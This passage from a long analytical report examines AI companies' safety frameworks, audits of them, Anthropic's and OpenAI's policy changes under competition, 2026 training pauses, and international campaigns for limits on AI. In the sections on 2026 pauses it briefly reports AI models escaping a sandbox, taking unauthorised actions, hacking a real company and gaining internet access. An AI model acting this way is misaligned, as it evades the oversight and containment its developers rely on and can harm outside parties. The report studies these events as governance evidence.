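The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Magic scored 11 percent, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

SaferAI's researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the absence of commitments that some other AI company had already made. The researchers accept that scores are also low partly because a young industry can't meet the standards of nuclear power.

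The frameworks were weakest on the details that would let an outsider catch a breach. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written policies, not their conduct. xAI's framework included a promise to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The researchers also checked only whether a provision existed, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to matter. Their score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

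The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, protection for whistleblowers, harm already done and military work. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got lower grades and only Meta got a higher one.

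The following table brings the three audits together for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
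| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |

The rankings are more informative than the percentages, which can't be compared across columns because SaferAI's standard was much stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three rankings, but SaferAI put Meta's framework slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's, while the index's experts graded Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments, where Google DeepMind had left itself more discretion. Other graders also give credit for safety research and published test reports. A company's written promises therefore do not reliably show how its overall safety work compares with a rival's.

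The index has its own biases. The Future of Life Institute supports a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call for one. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not. The experts also chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a subject. But several of their criticisms match SaferAI's, including the lack of measurable thresholds and of independent audits. They also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, too late for the testers to prevent any harm from that use.

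### How the practice spread

Anthropic developed the first framework with METR and published it in September 2023. Later that month, METR proposed a general version for other companies. METR fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm entrepreneur with an organisational platform. It still publishes sample frameworks and offers to help companies write their own.

The resulting documents look very similar. Like Anthropic's policy, most tie thresholds to safeguards for two to four of the same dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Shared advisers probably explain some of the similarity, since METR, SaferAI and the Frontier Model Forum have all helped companies with their frameworks.

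Chinese companies made a parallel set of promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before making them public, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

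The passages Zhang and colleagues quote contain no threshold at which a company would stop. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework either. A survey by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or attack computer systems, but it did not publish the results.

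Chinese developers still face binding rules. Since August 2023 they have had to register many public AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before launching them, though these rules mostly concern content, discrimination and data. Acharya's idea of localization seems to fit here, because Chinese companies and officials have taken up testing and monitoring, which suit an existing system of state approval, but have so far left out the public thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, but developers are free to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make thresholds compulsory by building them into China's disaster response system, which officials already trust.

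Elsewhere, legislators turned the companies' practice into law:

- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million.
- The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025, under which they must write a framework with measurable tiers of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond anything current models can do, and the company has to estimate when it will get there.

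Codification makes it harder for a company to publish nothing, as Mistral and Z.ai did, but it does less to control what a company publishes. Under the California law, a company still writes the framework that the state will hold it to, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A company worried about fines has a reason to write vaguely, since a regulator will find it hard to prove that the company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The European code leaves less room for this because it specifies more of what a framework must contain.

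### Has a threshold ever stopped a company?

The spread of frameworks looks like the start of a cascade, but the later frameworks are weaker. One company had a framework in September 2023, twelve had one by the end of 2025, and laws followed. SaferAI's 2025 grades average 29 percent for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which first published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and 16 percent for the other nine companies. The three early adopters also had some of the most capable models and more staff to work on safety, so a weaker framework need not mean a less sincere company. Still, the gap is what one would expect if later adopters mainly wanted to be seen to have a framework.

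Until keeping to a threshold would mean giving up a model, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is sincere about it or only imitating others. Thresholds have at least changed how some companies release models, even though safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its thresholds, so it released the model with better protection for the weights and stronger defences against users who try to get around its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

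In all these cases, though, the company released the model. None of the audits described here identifies a developer that gave up a model because its own framework required it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public comes closest, but the company said its policy had not required this. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of the framework, published that August, left them out.

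The thresholds may still constrain companies even though none is known to have stopped because of one. The Seoul promise requires a stop only if safeguards cannot bring the risk down, and perhaps they always have. A company might also have shelved a model without telling anyone. But companies may instead have set their thresholds too high or overestimated their safeguards, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while so few thresholds are measurable. Four of the leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause, some citing what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The evidence so far fits a spreading norm of testing models and publishing the results much better than a norm of stopping.

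The power to stop a model also belongs mostly to people who would gain from releasing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. The nuclear utilities' inspectors had the same weakness at Peach Bottom, where their warnings achieved little until the federal regulator closed the plant. The US government has already intervened in AI in a similar way. Within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order its suspension on national security grounds, without relying on Anthropic's thresholds.

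## AI developers' self-imposed limits under competition

The audits could not show whether a developer would keep a limit that put it at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. Between 2023 and December 2026, several developers faced that choice, or anticipated it and changed their promises first. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

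Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), at each threshold. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show it had met the required standard.

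Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its staff would build safeguards faster if they could not launch a model without them, and that rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top". It knew it probably could not carry out some of the strictest measures alone, but hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause from the start. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describe how it widened (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent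 safeguards, so ordinary carelessness by a rival was enough. The clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was unconditional. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Each change had a defensible reason, but a series of defensible changes can still erode a safety limit, as happened when NASA repeatedly accepted a little more damage to the space shuttle's seals.

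Anthropic had more trouble with its policy's threshold for AI research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold.

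### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

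Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of its development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. These measures would not guarantee that a foreign government couldn't steal the model.

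Anthropic added two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments". The company sets these goals and grades its own progress. It has met some of them, including one for an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards, which it finished almost three months early according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

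An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress.

- Anthropic is ahead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
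- Competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor is careless. A company would be most tempted to cut its own precautions in that situation, which may also be the most common. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

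Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives it a very high threshold in Granovetter's sense, because every competitor with such a model has to be careful before the promise applies. If even one kept its precautions secret, Anthropic could be released from the promise, because it would lack strong evidence of those precautions.

The reservations to the Geneva Protocol were also conditional, but a government that made them refrained from using gas until an enemy used it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed this order. Its old policy started with strict requirements, which the company could lower if rivals were lax. The new policy starts with weaker requirements, which the company will raise if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

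### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise in anticipation of pressure from rivals, not because a particular rival had forced it to.

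Another reason it gave was that tests had turned out to be far less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. It also cited the US government's turn towards competitiveness and growth, and the research organisation RAND's statement that the highest level on its security scale was "currently not possible".

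Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that released such a model after promising to pause would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, probably more forcefully than a report admitting high risk would.

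Critics also worried that people had lost trust in Anthropic and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing its most capable models.

On balance, they preferred an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They already doubted it would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much danger its models added. They also valued the new reports, especially because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

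Their point about incentives is stronger than Anthropic's point about collective action, which the existing escape clause already covered. A threshold that could halt the company gives its executives a reason to find that no model has crossed it. The trouble over Opus 4.6 shows how much discretion they had, though nothing public suggests they misused it. But a company can remove this temptation either by dropping the pause or by letting someone else decide when a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic only dropped the pause.

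Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's website. The company now says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. It was always free to pause, and the sentence names no condition that would oblige it to, so nobody could show that it had broken this promise.

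Other revisions changed who can check the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show the full report to only 200 or more employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model does not cross it just because AI does a growing share of the work, if overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing down.

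It is hard to tell whether version 3.0 led rivals to weaken their policies, as Williams and Freund feared. OpenAI and Google had made their best-known retreats a year earlier, so those cannot have been responses to it. In September 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

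### OpenAI's and Google's changes in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

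Having to announce the change constrains OpenAI, because outsiders would know it had used the clause. But its safeguards would be compared with those of the careless developer. If several companies had the same clause, one reckless release would allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. Such clauses could therefore create the market Anthropic feared, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

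In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Other contractors, among them Palantir, took over the Maven work. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI development.

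By then Google's rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. This sequence is consistent with the unravelling of a pledge in the threshold models, but a shared cause would also produce it. All three companies could see that military budgets for AI were growing and that opinion in Washington was changing. Human rights groups and some employees criticised Google, but it lost no major customer or partner over the decision, which suggests that the expectation of restraint was already weak in 2025.

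### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic kept two limits on military use despite much more serious consequences. In July 2025 it won a contract with the US Defense Department, and its model Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic did not allow anyone to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

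Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, two days after the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained limits similar to Anthropic's, but critics argued that these did little more than restate existing law.

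Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case continued.

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He said mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, an example of what March and Olsen call the logic of appropriateness. His main argument against autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough, so the second limit could lapse as models improve.

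The reactions to Anthropic's refusal are better evidence of a shared norm than the refusal itself. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court filing, although their employers were competing for the same work. AI researchers at different companies therefore seem to share some expectation about military use. That expectation did not stop OpenAI from reaching an agreement and taking the business. Anthropic also benefited, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend.

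These limits may have been easier for Anthropic to keep than the pledge to pause because they affected one customer and two uses. A pause could have stopped its next model, on which all its revenue would depend. The two limits were also simple enough for the public to understand, but few people could have judged whether a model had passed a threshold for AI research.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both companies stopped some of their training, although no published threshold is known to have required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

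Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had taken a similar step. After its models took unauthorised actions in incidents that it disclosed in July, it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped some tests of hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a step. OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own pause.

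In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). No joint pause followed, but OpenAI on its own halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the second pause in three months.

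OpenAI changed its practices both before and after ending its pause. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures may last longer than the pause did because they do not require OpenAI to fall behind its competitors.

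A developer has selfish reasons to stop a model that breaks out of its tests, because the model could damage the company's own systems or attack someone who then sues. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing some training may have hurt the company less than at another time. These pauses resemble the chemical industry's success in reducing accidents more than they resemble a sacrifice for the public.

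Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain this way, because the company said no incident had led to it. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, so that the model would more reliably act as people intend. Separately, it postponed the general release of some finished models until its filters against misuse were good enough, and limited its employees' use of another model while it improved monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

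The delay drew staff away from other work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company's shares had begun trading on 19 November after a record offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and they rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise, but it is at least some evidence that shareholders will not punish every pause.

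Anthropic was also under pressure from people whose approval it had long relied on. Several safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and a former employee addressed them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

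*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for slower development and a law to enforce it. It proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company is willing to wait if its rivals must do the same.

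Amodei also said he thinks recruits help spread good practice. When they tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he said those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. This resembles Petrova's account of states that lead in order to win praise. Recruits' feedback should work best for practices that they notice and that other companies can copy without giving up much.

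Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practice badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race justifies the second, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Anthropic's conduct in June gives this objection some support. On 5 June it called for a coordinated slowdown among leading developers, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which, according to The Next Web, became the most capable model available to the public.

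### Restricted access and withheld findings

Anthropic has kept restricting access to its most dangerous capabilities, and what began as an unusual decision about one model has become a routine part of how it sells its models. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. On 9 November 2026 it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

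That routine is a modest form of internalization, and it has probably lasted because Anthropic loses so little business by it. The company can still sell to nearly everyone, and vetted customers get a product that others can't buy. The routine would be harder to maintain if a rival offered the same abilities to anyone, since customers Anthropic turned away could go to the rival.

A harder case arose within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and state secrets. Early in December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and let only a small team continue, in coordination with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the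 findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Withholding the findings was easier than stopping the research because a norm for withholding them already existed. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the people who can fix it before they tell the public. Like the campaigners against landmines, the companies could apply an accepted rule to a new case. Publishing a working attack would also have brought them little but blame, and they could still take credit for the discovery later.

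Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is similar to Anthropic's for dropping its pause, but it is stronger here because defenders need to know about a weakness before they can replace the vulnerable system. A pause could leave them exposed to anyone who found the weakness independently.

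### What the episodes have in common

The table compares the episodes in which a company held back.

| Episode | Length | Did an incident come first? | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use | No end date | No | The customer |
| Anthropic's pause after the July incidents | Several weeks | Yes | Nobody outside until it was mostly over |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks | Yes | Mainly the company |
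| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Yes | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | No, according to the company | The company, and possibly its outside evaluators |
| Restricted access to Mythos 5.2 | No end date | No | Anyone who applies |
| Withheld cryptographic findings | No end date | No, but a discovery did | The companies and US officials |

The four limits on building were short, and three followed an incident. The limits without an end date restrict who may use a model or see a result, and let the company keep developing. This fits the prediction that companies more readily accept limits that do not hold back their best models. The military limits were the most expensive of this group, and their breach was the one a customer or court could most easily have exposed.

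Checking a pause is much harder. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could tell Anthropic's delay from a normal gap between models, since the company might have just finished pretraining one model and needed its computers for the later stages. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", so outsiders may be able to confirm such a delay in future. A public statement from one of these organizations, with dates and the amount of computing power involved, would be much better evidence than the company's essay.

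These episodes are too little evidence to establish that AI developers share a norm of pausing. Only two companies paused, within about four months, and each described its own conduct. Companies have little reason to announce that staff asked for a pause and executives refused, so the public record probably overrepresents the requests that were granted. The episodes also don't show what either company would have done if a rival had released a much better model during its pause. The pauses may have ended before either company faced that choice.

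Nobody has yet punished a developer for failing to pause in similar circumstances. Such punishment would be the clearest sign of an obligation on Jurkovich's test. No court or archive has released the minutes of these decisions either, so outsiders have nothing like Eisenhower's and Dulles's private complaints about a nuclear "taboo". Comparable evidence would be messages in which executives complained that others' expectations kept them from training or releasing a model.

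## AI restraint among governments

Anthropic's chief executive wants a law that would make every developer wait before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. No government can easily impose such a law on developers in a rival country, so a lasting limit on the most capable models would need some shared expectation among governments, especially those of the United States and China.

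### The campaigners

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of AI safety organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did several leading Chinese academics, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

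The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the call easier to sign. One signatory is the Chinese developer Z.ai, which in June 2026 still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute made a narrower and stricter demand in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories from both sides of American politics, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen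 and the evangelical leader Walter Kim.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not establish that, because someone who wants regulation may also want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

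*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the call for a ban. Its supporters include teachers' and actors' unions and conservative Christian groups, and the campaign organisation Ekō is collecting public signatures for it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also refers readers to an article on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

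Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that the Pope told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that many of the right principles are already known, but that the world lacks the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He has not organised a petition or proposed a limit on building models, but he has the moral stature that Finnemore and Sikkink thought could make an adopter critical to a norm's success. He also leads the Holy See, which can join treaties and belongs to the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons.

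In autumn 2026 a campaign called Team Human took the argument to a much larger audience. Its statement asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The signatories, who include YouTube creators such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, together have more than 300 million subscribers. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* proposes tracking the specialised chips used to build AI and creating an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear materials. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the public's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

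The creators gave different reasons for signing. One cited the AI models that broke out of a test and hacked a real company in July, another misinformation, and a third the environment. A broad coalition helps get lawmakers' attention, but its members may disagree about which limit would satisfy them, since a delay in training does little for someone worried about misinformation.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them may have high thresholds in Granovetter's sense, meaning that they would be willing to see their own employer slow down only if its rivals did the same.

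All these campaigns belong to the emergence stage, but politicians have begun to respond. Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI that Canada should negotiate a verified international ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress in December to pause advanced AI development, according to Millonte (2026), *Why does Bernie Sanders call for a pause on AI development?* The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

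But no governments signed the red lines call, though former ministers did, and by early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement it demanded. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up safeguards within another year.

### Four summits

Governments have discussed the dangers of AI at a series of summits since 2023. More countries have endorsed the main declaration over time, but the declarations have dealt less and less with dangerous models.

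| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain, 27 other countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | Risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level, and 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the United States and Britain | Access, jobs and sustainability |
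| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Economic and social development |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes their agreement as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but they accepted no limit on what anyone could build.

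In Seoul, ministers went a little further by agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, while companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The ministers' agreement was the closest the summits came to a restraint norm for governments. China took part in the meeting but did not endorse the ministers' statement.

The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and safety was one of its many subjects. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States then refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, but its stated reasons were that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain's real reason was to stay close to the new American administration.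 Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States did endorse the declaration, which asked only for voluntary cooperation. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

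The governments in New Delhi endorsed a different text from the one at Bletchley Park, and the later text was easier to accept, so the increase from 28 to 86 countries does not show a norm cascade. The text changed partly because most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developer and have more reason to worry about access to AI than about its most advanced forms. The summits helped some testing bodies to form and led to a regular scientific report on AI risks, so the expectation that governments should study dangerous models has spread to some extent. An expectation that they should also limit such models began to emerge in 2023 and 2024 but then stalled.

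### Nuclear decisions and military AI

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this about their own forces in 2022, but China had not joined them.

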